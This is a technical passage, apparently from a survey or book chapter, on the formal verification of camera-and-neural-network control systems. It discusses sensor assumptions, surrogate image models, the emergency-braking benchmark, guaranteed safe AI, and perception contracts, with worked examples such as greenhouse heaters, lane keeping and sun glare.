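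The objection defeats any argument that relies only on the gap between formal and physical objects. The same gap exists for seL4, which engineers have good reason to trust. Anyone who thinks perception networks are a special case has to show that the assumption about the camera and network is harder to support than the assumptions engineers normally make about hardware and sensors.

### Where the assumption about the sensor goes

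In the 1990s the software engineers David Parnas and Jan Madey proposed a standard way to document a control system, in which the assumption about the sensor has a place of its own. They distinguished four groups of variables. Monitored quantities m are the features of the world that the system should respond to, inputs i are what the software reads, outputs o are what it writes, and controlled quantities k are the features of the world that it affects. Five relations connect them:

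- NAT(m, k) holds for the combinations that nature allows.
- IN(m, i) holds if the sensors may give reading i when the true value is m.
- SOFT(i, o) describes the software.
- OUT(o, k) describes the motors, valves and switches.
- REQ(m, k) states what the system must achieve.

The software is acceptable if, for all values of the variables,

NAT(m, k), IN(m, i), SOFT(i, o) and OUT(o, k) together imply REQ(m, k).

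Suppose a greenhouse heater must be on whenever the air is below 5 °C. The thermometer may be off by up to 0.5 °C, so IN(m, i) holds when the reading i is within 0.5 °C of the air temperature m. A threshold of 5 °C in the software would fail, because air at 4.8 °C could give a reading of 5.3 °C. If the software instead switches the heater on at any reading below 5.5 °C, the heater will be on whenever the air is below 5 °C, because the reading will then be below 5.5 °C. This proof is complete, but it takes IN as given. The evidence for IN has to come from whoever made or tested the thermometer.

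A perception network fits this scheme in two ways. If it counts as part of the software, i is the camera image, and IN has to relate each street scene to the images it can produce, which nobody can write down. If the network counts as part of the sensor, i is the short description z, and IN is easy to write. For TaxiNet, IN could require the estimate to be within 1 m and 5° of the truth. Soundness then means that the real camera and network always satisfy IN. In both cases, the proof assumes a relation between the world and the input, and somebody has to support that assumption by other means.

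The letter m in the greenhouse proof is only a symbol. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how engineers write requirements, used designations to tie such symbols to the world. A designation is an informal description that lets people recognise what a formal term stands for. The designation of m could be "m is the air temperature in degrees Celsius in the middle of the greenhouse, one metre above the floor". Nobody can prove a designation, but a gardener and an instrument maker who read this one would measure the same thing. Zave and Jackson advised engineers to designate a small number of terms and define the others formally from them.

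A designation for "pedestrian" might be "a person on foot on or beside the road". This leaves open whether the term includes a kneeling road worker, a cyclist pushing a bicycle, or a passenger with one leg out of a taxi. Someone has to decide each case, and two careful people may disagree.

Even a simple sensor with no neural network can respond to something other than what its designers wanted to detect. Smith mentions traffic lights that use metal detectors buried in the road to tell when a vehicle is waiting. Bicycles contain too little iron to trigger them, so cyclists often have trouble at such lights. The detectors work correctly as metal detectors, but it is a mistake to conclude from "no metal" that nobody is waiting.

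### Calibrating a thermometer and a radar altimeter

The greenhouse proof assumed that the thermometer's error is at most 0.5 °C at every temperature. The maker can test the thermometer at only a few temperatures, and relies on physics to infer that the bound holds at the others.

A common industrial thermometer measures the electrical resistance of a platinum wire, which rises with temperature. For a wire with a resistance of 100 ohms at 0 °C, the standard formula above freezing is

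R(T) = 100 × (1 + 0.0039083 T − 0.0000005775 T²).

Suppose an engineer measures the resistance at only two temperatures, in melting ice (0 °C, 100.00 ohms) and in boiling water at normal pressure (100 °C, 138.51 ohms), and uses a straight line between the two points to convert resistance to temperature. The true curve bends slightly, so the line is a little wrong in between. A theorem about interpolation limits the error. If the second derivative of a curve never exceeds K in size, a straight line between two points on it a distance *d* apart differs from the curve by at most K*d*²/8. For platinum K is 0.0001155, so with *d* = 100 the largest error is 0.144 ohms, or just under 0.4 °C. This leaves about 0.1 °C of the 0.5 °C allowance for measurement errors. A third calibration point at 50 °C would cut the interpolation error to about 0.1 °C.

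Two measurements support a claim about infinitely many temperatures only because the engineer knows K, the limit on how sharply the resistance curve can bend. A curve that shoots up to 300 ohms at 37 °C and drops straight back could also pass through both measured points, but she rules it out because of what physicists know about platinum. Without such a limit, the error between calibration points could be arbitrarily large, even if she measured a thousand of them.

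A radar altimeter relies on an even simpler law. It sends a radio signal down from an aircraft and times the echo. The distance to the reflecting surface is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light. A delay of one microsecond therefore means 150 m, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. The cables add a fixed delay, which an engineer can measure once at a known height and subtract from the delay measured at any other height.

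The law gives the distance to whatever returned the echo. We have to assume separately that this was the ground, and over dense forest it may not be. At Thule the law of reflection held and the radar received real echoes from a real object, but the designers' list of things that could return an echo was incomplete. In the notation used for networks, the station's output was "missiles", and the state of the world was not in γ(missiles).

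### Degree or kind

One can argue that a thermometer and a network differ only in degree. The formula for platinum is itself a summary of measurements, and thermometers also depend on conditions that their users may overlook, such as sunlight on the casing. egdaylight relays Parnas's example of a circuit that engineers check with Ohm's law. The circuit may then overheat, which changes its resistance, and fail even though the calculation was right. Paulson quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that nobody knows the limitations of an empirical law. On this view, a camera and network depend on more conditions than a platinum wire does and respond to them less regularly, but the engineer's task is the same. It is easier in one way, because the network's formula is known exactly.

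An engineer could try to calibrate TaxiNet by the same reasoning as for the thermometer. Suppose that, in one light and at one heading, the distance estimate changes by at most 2 m for each metre the aircraft moves sideways. She takes test photographs at half-metre intervals across the taxiway, so every position in between is within 0.25 m of a tested one. Over that distance the estimate changes by at most 0.5 m and the true distance by at most 0.25 m, so the error can exceed the error at the nearest tested position by at most 0.75 m. If every tested error is 0.25 m or less, the estimate is within 1 m of the true distance at every position, in that light and at that heading.

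The case for a difference in kind begins with the 2 m figure, which serves as K. Physicists knew how platinum behaves before the engineer took any measurements, but nobody has a comparable law for the camera and network together. She could try to calculate a limit by combining how fast the image changes as the aircraft moves with how fast the network's output changes with the image. Both rates can be very large. When the edge of a white line crosses a pixel, a tiny movement changes that pixel from dark to bright. Hsieh and colleagues point out that image networks have fragile decision boundaries and that small deliberate changes to an image can mislead them. A calculated limit may therefore be correct but far too loose to support a tolerance of 1 m.

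If no usable limit is available, she gets no closer to a proof by testing more photographs. Paulson makes the same point about testing computers in general. A driver who has taken a car round the block can predict fairly well how it will handle a steep hill, but a car that behaved like a computer, he writes, might drive beautifully and still explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Conditions other than position make the problem worse. If ten of them mattered and each had ten settings, the engineer would have to photograph ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years at one per second. This alone is only a difference of degree from ordinary sensors, and she could reduce it by narrowing the scope. Unlisted conditions are a more serious problem. Thermometers have them too, but physics gives reasons to think that most features of the surroundings affect the wire only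 through its temperature, if at all. The colour of the greenhouse door, for instance, makes no difference to the reading. A network computes its output from the whole image, and it may use any feature that correlated with the right answer in training, such as a shadow that usually falls on one side of the taxiway.

TaxiNet's distance estimate seems to differ from an ordinary sensor's reading in degree rather than in kind. The true value is a length that a surveyor can measure, and geometry relates it to the position of the painted line in the image. The engineer lacks a good limit on how far real images and the network's response depart from that geometry. In a hangar with fixed lamps, fresh paint and a clean lens, she might find a limit that other engineers would accept, and she could then extend it to more conditions as evidence accumulated.

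A pedestrian detector has no known limit on what it will output for untested cases. It also lacks a reference like melting ice, which fixes the right answer without anyone's judgement, because the people who label the test images decide who counts as a pedestrian. There is also no scale that places untested cases between tested ones. For example, a man in a rain cape is not halfway between a woman in a coat and a child on a scooter in any sense that limits what the network will output for him. Interpolation needs such a scale to give an error bound, so in this respect the detector differs in kind from an ordinary sensor.

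## Proofs that rest on a formal model of the camera and the scene

Nobody can prove soundness for the real camera because nobody has defined c and e, so some researchers supply a definition. They write or train a function, called a surrogate, that computes an image from a state. They then prove that the cycle of perception, control and motion is safe when the surrogate replaces the camera. Some surrogates are built from textbook geometry, and others are neural networks trained to imitate camera images.

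### What the proof covers

Write r(x, w) for the image that the surrogate produces in state x under conditions w, and W for the set of values that w may take. The real conditions e include everything that affects a photograph, whereas w includes only what the engineers chose to model. If they modelled only the height of the sun, W might be the range from 0° to 90°. One turn of the modelled cycle is

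x′ = f(x, g(h(r(x, w)))),

with the same network h, controller g and dynamics f as before. Every term now has a formal definition, so a verifier can try to prove that no run from a given set of states reaches an unsafe one, whatever values in W the conditions take along the way.

The verifier usually works with boxes of states, for example all distances between 30 and 30.6 m combined with all speeds between 12 and 12.3 m/s. It bounds each pixel that r can produce from the box, then the network's output for images within those bounds, then the action, and then the next state. This gives a new box that contains every state the system could reach in one step. Each calculation is sound in the same way as the addition table for signs, but it also adds some imprecision, so the boxes tend to grow as the run gets longer. When a box overlaps the unsafe states, the verifier can split the starting box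 and try again.

To carry the safety proof over to the real vehicle, an engineer needs one more premise:

c(x, e) ∈ r(x, W) for every state x and all conditions e in scope.

Here r(x, W) is the set of all images that the surrogate can produce in state x, and the premise requires it to contain every image that the real camera can produce in that state. If it does, every run of the real system is also a run of the model. The model is then an over-approximation, so if it is safe, the real system is also safe, by the argument that Clarke and colleagues gave for transition systems.

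A weaker premise would do, because the controller receives only the network's output:

h(c(x, e)) ∈ h(r(x, W)) for every state x and all conditions e in scope.

The real image may then differ from all the modelled ones, as long as the network gives the same output for it as for one of them. Hsieh, Li and colleagues place this condition on their simplified model M, with M(x) = h(r(x, W)). Both premises involve c, so no verifier can establish either by calculation.

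### Runway edges and coloured triangles

The geometry of a runway approach determines much of what should appear in an aircraft's camera image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this to verify a neural network that controls a landing. Santa Cruz and Shoukry objected to learned surrogates because researchers had only tested them on samples, and they derived their own surrogate from the equations of a pinhole camera. Their scene consists of the two long edges of a runway, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 otherwise.

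Existing verifiers handle networks built from units that output max(0, a), so Santa Cruz and Shoukry rewrote the camera as a network of this kind, with weights they worked out by hand. These units can only compute piecewise linear functions, but perspective involves dividing by distance. They therefore described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway edges fall in the image, which moves the division into the dynamics. In these coordinates, whether an edge crosses one side of a pixel depends on whether certain pairs of numbers have the same sign. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, and |a| equals max(0, a) + max(0, −a), so the units can carry out the test. This takes 68 units per pixel for each edge, or 34,816 for the whole image.

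The camera and controller then form a single network from the aircraft's state to its action. The states fall into 4,096 small regions, and checking one region took 76 seconds on average. The paper gives times for 100 random regions and for the first 500, and reports that the controller stayed out of a specified unsafe region. The search covered the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

Only the aircraft's position and pitch vary in this surrogate, so W has a single member. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the absence of noise as a limitation. For the premise to hold, a real camera would have to produce 1s exactly where the runway edges fall and none for taxiways, rows of lights, painted numbers or anything else. Another program would have to reduce the photograph to this line drawing, and that reduction is itself a perception task.

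*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, allows much richer scenes, built from coloured triangles as in computer graphics. Its vehicles are a simulated quadcopter that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. In both, a network maps the image to one of a few directions.

Habeeb and colleagues' tool computes an interval image for a small region of camera positions, giving each pixel a range of red, green and blue values. They prove that the interval image contains every image visible from the region. If the scene is a red triangle on a white background, a pixel that lies inside the triangle from every position in the region gets red 255, green 0 and blue 0. A pixel near the edge, which is red from some positions and white from others, gets red 255 and the full range from 0 to 255 for green and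 blue. These ranges also include yellow, which never appears there, so the interval image over-approximates. If two triangles could cover the same pixel, the tool drops the farther one only when it can show that the farther one is always hidden.

A network verifier then finds every direction the network might output for images within those ranges, and the tool follows each one to a new region. If some path hits a triangle, the tool splits the region to check whether the collision is real, much as the traffic-light tool tested its counterexample. It can do this because it can compute the scene's images. The procedure reports "safe" if and only if every run in that scene is safe.

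The proofs take a long time to compute. In a scene with several buildings, the tool took 48 minutes to prove that a 6.5 m flight starting anywhere in a region of one cubic centimetre was safe. A 10.5 m flight through a 68,400-edge model of part of London took 82 hours. Five runs over 25.5 m had produced no verdict after 20 hours. In all of these tests, the colours are fixed, nothing in the scene moves and the camera always points the same way, so W again has one member.

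To connect their proof to real vehicles, Habeeb and colleagues cite studies in which most behaviour that was safe in simulation was also safe on a real track. This is useful evidence for testing in simulation, but the proof's premise covers all behaviour, and the exceptions could include a crash that the proof was supposed to rule out.

### Simulators, moving parts and scenes from photographs

Carmakers already own elaborate functions from states to images, namely their driving simulators. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose using a simulator as the missing specification. A simulator takes the number and positions of pedestrians as parameters and draws them, so within its images the question of where the pedestrians are has an exact answer. The engineer can require the network to recover the relevant parameters, to within some tolerance, from every image that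 the simulator could ever produce. In the present notation, the requirement is

x ∈ γ(h(r(x, w))) for every state x and every w in W,

which is soundness with r in place of c. Together with either premise about the camera, it implies soundness for the real system.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues ask that the simulated images look enough like real ones and cover diverse enough situations, which is an informal version of the premise. Their example is much simpler than a driving simulator. A short script puts white pixels on a small black image, and the network must raise an alert if any are in the lower half. They defer the results to a later version of the paper and leave open how to express a realistic simulator in a form that a verifier can use.

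*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) covers scenes with a few rigid parts, such as an arm with two links. When the first joint turns, the first link rotates in the image, and the second link both rotates and shifts to stay attached to the end of the first. For a range of joint angles, say 45° to 50°, the method bounds every pixel of each part separately and then overlays the parts. Many earlier verifiers instead let each pixel vary by a small amount, which describes motion poorly because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel.

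Bounding the 100-by-100-pixel colour images that the arm's controller might receive took 26 seconds per step. The bounds are sound for images composed in this way, and a controller that received only such images would satisfy the premise automatically. Estornell and colleagues say that using the method outside simulation would require further guarantees.

These methods need an existing model of the scene. Gaussian splatting builds one from photographs by adjusting the position, colour and opacity of many thousands of blurred blobs until they reproduce the pictures. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute bounds on each pixel's value when the camera's position and angle may vary. Two blobs may change places in depth as the camera moves, and counting both as the front one overestimates how bright the pixel can be. Li and colleagues therefore compare the blobs in pairs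 instead of sorting them by depth. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound on a pixel's red value from 0.65 to 0.575. The highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

The bounds are much looser for real scenes. In a garden reconstructed from photographs, the camera could move by up to 0.05 units along one axis. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds on a pixel's colour was 1.10, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. Sampling camera positions gave an average gap of 0.08. A network verifier given these bounds would have to allow for images of almost any colour. Dividing the range of positions into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. The soundness theorem applies to the blobs, which record the garden as it looked when photographed. Any change in light since then must be modelled as an explicit range of blob colours.

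### Learned generators and the emergency-braking benchmark

A learned image generator removes the need to build a scene. The study that supplied the taxiing controller's steering formula trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from the training images. The GAN produces runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers that account for all other variation. Akinwande and colleagues point out that these numbers have no direct physical meaning, so even when a proof covers a whole range of them, no one can tell from it which weather or light it covers.

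Their alternative, a "stochastic world model", is a small network whose extra inputs are physical quantities with stated ranges. They tested it on taxiing and on an emergency-braking task, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 camera image, and a controller turns the estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command 20 times a second. Starting distances range from 0 to 60 m and starting speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, and a grid divides these states into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified if the car provably stops in time from every state in it, for every image the world model can produce, and as falsified if sampling finds even one crash.

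Cai, Fan and Bak had introduced the benchmark in 2025, with GANs as surrogates.

| Surrogate | Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

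Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 3,868 open cells, using about 1,030 hours on a powerful graphics processor. More than half of the verified cells needed backward analysis, which starts from the crash, identifies the states that could lead to it, and shows that the car is in none of them partway through the run. The researchers don't claim that the result holds despite rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

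The images can affect whether the car stops in time in only about 30% of the area of starting states. By the paper's equations, the car slows at 7.93 m/s² under full braking and at 2.53 m/s² with no braking. In about 31% of the area, it is too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time, which accounts for most of the falsified cells. In about 39%, it stops in time even if it never brakes. The earlier verifier proved fewer cells than this 39%, so at least some of the cells it left open are due to loose bounds rather than a difficulty with perception.

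Nobody had reported verification results for the colour version at 20 decisions a second. Its surrogate is a world model with 28,591 parameters, and the only condition it models is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 drives in the driving simulator CARLA and trained the model on 150 of them. Training took about half a minute. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

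The colour result is for a simpler perception network than the one in the released benchmark. The released network uses attention, which weighs parts of an image against each other and which verifiers can only bound loosely. In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. The larger network had an average error of 0.17 m, against 0.38 m for the simpler one, so an engineer who wants the proof today would have to use the less accurate network.

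Akinwande and colleagues measured the fidelity of the surrogates' images by comparing them with frames that were not in the world models' training data. Pixel error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
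| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models do better throughout, with far fewer parameters. But the verifier settled all 10,000 cells with the greyscale GAN, which has the lowest similarity in the table and a typical pixel error of 47 levels out of 255.

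Even the best of these figures doesn't test the premise that a frame belongs to the set r(x, W), because each compares the frame with a single image from the surrogate. For the colour model, that set is a curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions, since only the sun's altitude changes the image at a given distance. Frames that differ from the model's image by 30 levels per pixel, even when the model has the correct altitude, almost certainly do not lie on the curve. The stronger premise is therefore false even for CARLA's frames, and the proof can carry over only through the weaker premise.

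Akinwande and colleagues offer some evidence on the weaker premise by plotting the network's distance estimates for the surrogate's images next to its estimates for the original frames. The plot shows the median and the middle half of the estimates, but safety depends on the extremes. They state that they measured fidelity empirically and that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". That camera is itself simulated, so applying the result to a real car would also require relating the simulated camera to a real one.

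### Sun glare

Suppose a braking proof covers a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 m from an obstacle. Full braking would stop the car in about 25 m. The sun is low and straight ahead, and light scattering in the lens washes out the obstacle. The surrogate has no variable for glare, and none of its training frames contained any. Given a bright, featureless image, the network outputs a distance of 60 m, and the controller does not brake.

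The car then slows only at the unbraked rate. After 1.2 seconds, or 24 images, it has covered 22 m and is still travelling at 17 m/s. It needs slightly more than the remaining 18 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle even if the glare clears and the network outputs the correct distance from then on. If the glare persists, the impact speed is about 50 km/h.

Every theorem in the proof is still true, but the proof covers only runs in which each image comes from r(x, W), and the glare image does not. If the network had produced the same estimate for the washed-out image as it does for some modelled image at 40 m, the weaker premise would have held and the car would have stopped.

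The engineers could add a variable for the strength of the glare and run the verifier again. Some previously verified cells might then be falsified. The new proof would still not cover a raindrop on the lens, alone or combined with glare. Girard-Satabin and colleagues recall a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The truck and the sky are each easy to model, but somebody has to think of combining them. A simulator with parameters for both covers the combination automatically. This is an advantage over a list of hand-picked test scenes, but it doesn't help with a condition that has no parameter.

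### Whether the problem has only moved

A critic could say that the engineer has gained nothing. At first she had to assume that the network's output was correct for every real image. Now she can prove that the car is safe on the images r produces, but she has to assume that r produces the images a real camera would. If r is learned, she is relying on a second neural network with a harder task, because it has to get 3,072 pixel values right and the first has to get only one distance right.

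The perception network and the world model may also lack training on the same conditions. Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour version's perception network on the same CARLA frames as the world model. If a condition is missing from those frames, the perception network hasn't learned to handle it and the world model doesn't produce it, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Defenders of surrogates can reply that r is easier to examine than h, because the laws of optics describe how a scene produces an image, while no comparable laws describe how to recover the scene from the image. An inspector can put a car 40 m from an obstacle, take a photograph, and compare it with r's image for 40 m. If W is defined by physical variables such as the sun's altitude, she can also see which conditions it includes and notice that glare is missing. Statistical tests can estimate, with a stated confidence,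 how often the surrogate matches new data.

Failures in the model are also useful, even when the model is imperfect, because each one is a specific run that engineers can try to reproduce on a test track. A safety verdict gives them no single run to check. Habeeb and colleagues cite studies in which most of the unsafe simulated runs were unsafe in reality too.

Evidence for the stronger premise, c(x, e) ∈ r(x, W), can also be reused. The premise doesn't refer to the network, so the evidence remains valid when engineers retrain or replace the network. Estornell and colleagues set up each scene once and can then verify any controller in it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues would verify the perception network once and combine that proof with separate proofs for different countries' traffic rules.

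This reply is strongest for hand-built scenes and weakest for learned ones. The colour world model almost certainly fails the stronger premise, and the weaker premise does involve h. Evidence that one network responds to r's images as it does to real ones is little evidence about the next network, which may respond to details that did not affect the first. Inspecting the images by eye has a similar limit, because h may respond differently to two images that look alike to a person.

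An engineer can make the premise easier to satisfy by adding a margin to every pixel, as in an interval image. With a wide enough margin, r(x, W) contains every possible image and the premise is certainly true. But the network could then output anything, and on the braking benchmark a proof could cover only the 39% of starting states from which the car stops without its brakes. Choosing a margin between that extreme and a thin curve of images involves the same trade-off as choosing the size of γ.

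### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this strategy to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be absolute or a bound on the probability of harm. Clark Barrett, who worked on the braking benchmark with Akinwande, is a co-author.

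They argue that tests alone cannot give high assurance for powerful systems, because tests cover only the situations somebody tried. Every safety argument assumes something about the world, and an explicit world model puts those assumptions where experts can examine and dispute them. They also grade world models by how much confidence each kind deserves. A trained black-box simulator ranks low, and the GANs of the braking benchmark would belong there. Models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and hand-derived runway geometry is close to these. Models proved to be sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws rank higher still. For a camera, such a proof would derive r from optics. The premise would then reduce to the claims that the laws are right and that the description of the scene leaves nothing out. The second claim failed in the glare example.

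In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is valid only within its symbolic model, so strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. He also argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never produce a dangerous virus, for example, would require predicting what a new sequence does in a human body. Even an adequate model would need sufficiently detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

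The first objection resembles Fetzer's and applies equally to verified operating systems. The point about complexity is harder to answer. Defenders can say that a world model need not be accurate if it overestimates the danger, as the planner for hidden traffic does when it assumes a vehicle behind every blind edge. That planner works because a few ranges of speed and direction cover nearly everything a hidden vehicle might do and still leave the car a safe path. It is much less clear what ranges would cover the effects of an unknown virus and still allow the synthesiser to make anything.

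## Perception contracts: proving the rest of the system under an assumed error bound

For each state x, a perception contract gives a set M(x) of outputs that perception may produce. It does not model the image, whereas a surrogate has to generate every pixel even though the controller receives only the short description that the network computes from them. The engineer proves that the vehicle stays safe whichever output in M(x) the controller receives. She then has to determine whether the real camera and network produce only outputs in these sets.

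### Two conditions and a short proof

Let I again be a set of states, all of them safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract by two conditions. In the present notation they are:

1. Conformance: h(c(x, e)) ∈ M(x) for every x in I and all conditions e in scope.
2. Correctness: f(x, g(z)) ∈ I for every x in I and every z in M(x).

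Conformance and correctness together imply safety. The argument is the earlier one about γ, except that M maps each state to its allowed outputs, whereas γ maps each output to its allowed states. For any x in I, the network's output z is in M(x) by conformance, so the next state f(x, g(z)) is in I by correctness. A vehicle that starts in I therefore never leaves it.

A verifier can prove correctness, which concerns only f, g and M. Conformance involves the camera, so engineers can only test it.

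The proof also relies on f, the model of the surroundings. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) include a separate premise in their safety theorem that the model must allow everything the real surroundings can do. A model of a car on dry tarmac fails this premise on ice, even if the network's output is exactly right.

### A car in its lane

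Suppose a car is d metres from the centre of its lane, with d positive to the left, and must stay within 1.5 m of the centre. The network outputs an estimate z of d, and at each step the controller corrects half of the estimated offset:

d′ = d − 0.5z.

If the estimate is right, the offset halves at every step. If it is wrong, the car is still within its limits after the step as long as −1.5 ≤ d − 0.5z ≤ 1.5. Solving for z gives

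M(d) = [2d − 3, 2d + 3].

This is the weakest contract, because it allows every output that is safe at offset d. Any other contract that satisfies correctness allows a subset of these outputs.

When the car is in the centre of the lane, the contract allows any estimate between −3 and 3 m. At the left edge, where d = 1.5, the estimate must lie between 0 and 6 m. The contract allows an estimate of 5.5 m there, even though it is wrong by 4 m, because the car only overshoots to 1.25 m right of the centre. An estimate of −0.1 m is wrong by only 1.6 m but violates the contract, because the car would move out to 1.55 m left of the centre. At the edge, it is therefore more important for the network to identify the correct side of the centre than to estimate the distance accurately.

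A single error limit for the whole lane would have to be 1.5 m, the largest error that is safe in both directions at the edges, and would rule out harmless errors of between 1.5 m and 3 m in the centre. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network satisfies the contract. A network that always overestimates the distance from the centre by 1 m satisfies it, but one that is perfect everywhere except at the left edge, where it outputs −0.1 m, does not.

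The contract also defines what an output means in the proof. It allows an estimate of 3 m at every offset from 0 to 1.5 m, so γ(3) within the lane is that whole range. An output of "3 m to the left" therefore means only that the car is not right of the centre.

Zero lies in M(d) for every offset in the lane, so a network that ignores the camera and always outputs 0 satisfies this contract. The proof is valid because nothing in the model pushes the car sideways. If wind and the slope of the road can shift the car by up to 0.2 m per step, the weakest contract shrinks to [2d − 2.6, 2d + 2.6]. This interval excludes 0 at both edges of the lane, so a network that always outputs 0 no longer satisfies the contract.

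The range of acceptable estimates depends on the requirement as well as the dynamics. If the engineer requires that the car never move further from the centre, so that |d′| ≤ |d|, then the estimate of a leftward offset d must lie between 0 and 4d.

| True offset d | Stay within 1.5 m | Stay within 1.5 m despite shifts of 0.2 m | Never move further from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −3 to 3 | −2.6 to 2.6 | 0 only |
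| 0.1 m | −2.8 to 3.2 | −2.4 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 1 m | −1 to 5 | −0.6 to 4.6 | 0 to 4 |
| 1.5 m | 0 to 6 | 0.4 to 5.6 | 0 to 6 |

No camera can satisfy the last column's requirement near the centre, where the allowed range shrinks to a single number, even though the requirement sounds cautious and is easy to prove for perfect perception.

### Sizing the contract by the safety requirement

Real steering laws involve angles and steering limits, so one line of algebra is not enough to derive the contract. In 2021, Hsieh and colleagues set out to build contracts that are safe, close to the real network's behaviour and simple enough for a designer to understand. Their sets are discs whose centre and radius come from different sources.

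They first divide the states into a grid, for example by offset and heading. Within each cell, they run the network on labelled images and fit a linear formula that predicts its output from the true values. The formula captures any regular bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far left. Its prediction becomes the centre of the disc. They then use an optimization program to search for the output nearest to the centre that would take the vehicle out of I from some state in the cell, and set the radius just below that distance. Correctness therefore holds by construction, but conformance, meaning how often the network's outputs fall inside the disc, is not guaranteed.

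Hsieh and colleagues also added each contract to the C code of the controller and the vehicle model and checked the result with CBMC, a tool that searches C programs for violations of stated properties. The code can differ from the formula the optimizer used. For example, the steering law divides by the car's speed, so the code uses a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero.

Their first test case was a small electric vehicle in a simulator, driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. A widely used network called LaneNet found the lane markings, and further code turned them into an offset and a heading. The images covered roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The contracts had to ensure that a combined measure of offset and heading error never increased. The finest grid had 160 cells, and computing all its contracts took 18 minutes.

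For each cell, Hsieh and colleagues used at least 300 images to measure how often the network's output fell inside the disc. On the finest grid, the rate exceeded 90% in several cells. Finer grids had higher rates because a linear formula fits a small cell better and one bad state no longer limits the radius for a large area. Rates were also higher when they tested only on two-lane roads.

The fit was poor around the centre of the lane, where the discs were tiny or empty for the reason shown in the last column of the table. This gap disappeared when Hsieh and colleagues replaced the requirement with a fixed limit on the combined error. The fit was also poor in two corners of the grid, under either requirement. In those corners the car is near the edge and its camera points away from the centre of the lane. Astorga and colleagues, who studied the same vehicle, report that the network often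 fails there and the controller steers off the road.

The second case was a farm robot that drives between rows of crops 0.76 m apart. It hits the plants if it strays more than 0.38 m from the middle, and its network becomes so inaccurate at headings beyond 30° that the robot may never recover. The images came from five simulated fields, three of corn and two of tobacco at different stages of growth. The robot's network, steering law and dynamics differ from those in the first case, but the results had the same pattern, with poor conformance near the robot's target path and in two corners.

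### Learning a contract from examples

A disc is a poor fit for the set of safe outputs. At the lane edge in the worked example, safe estimates run from 0 to 6 m, but a disc centred on the true value of 1.5 m can cover only 0 to 3 m without including unsafe estimates. Astorga and colleagues therefore let contracts be decision trees, which combine simple inequalities about the true and estimated values.

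Their tool starts from images with known offsets and headings. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts every example in which the network's output was safe. A solver then searches for an unsafe pair of true and estimated values that the tree also accepts. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it as a negative example and proposes a new tree, and this repeats until the solver finds no more.

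With 24,144 images of the lane-keeping vehicle and speeds from 2.5 to 3 m/s, the most flexible version of the tool found a contract in each of 40 grid cells. At a fixed speed, the best version's contracts covered all the safe training examples in the cells where it succeeded, while the discs covered about 95% in the easier cells and 51% in the harder ones. The tool took about 95 seconds per cell, compared with five seconds for a disc.

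The trees are harder to understand. One first adds the true offset, true heading, estimated offset and estimated heading, and compares the sum with 0.163. Astorga and colleagues consider such a contract readable but doubt that a person could write one.

Correctness is also slightly less certain than the definition suggests. The solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns pairs that the tree already excludes. If it returns only such pairs, the tool accepts the contract. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that they have not technically proved the contract safe then.

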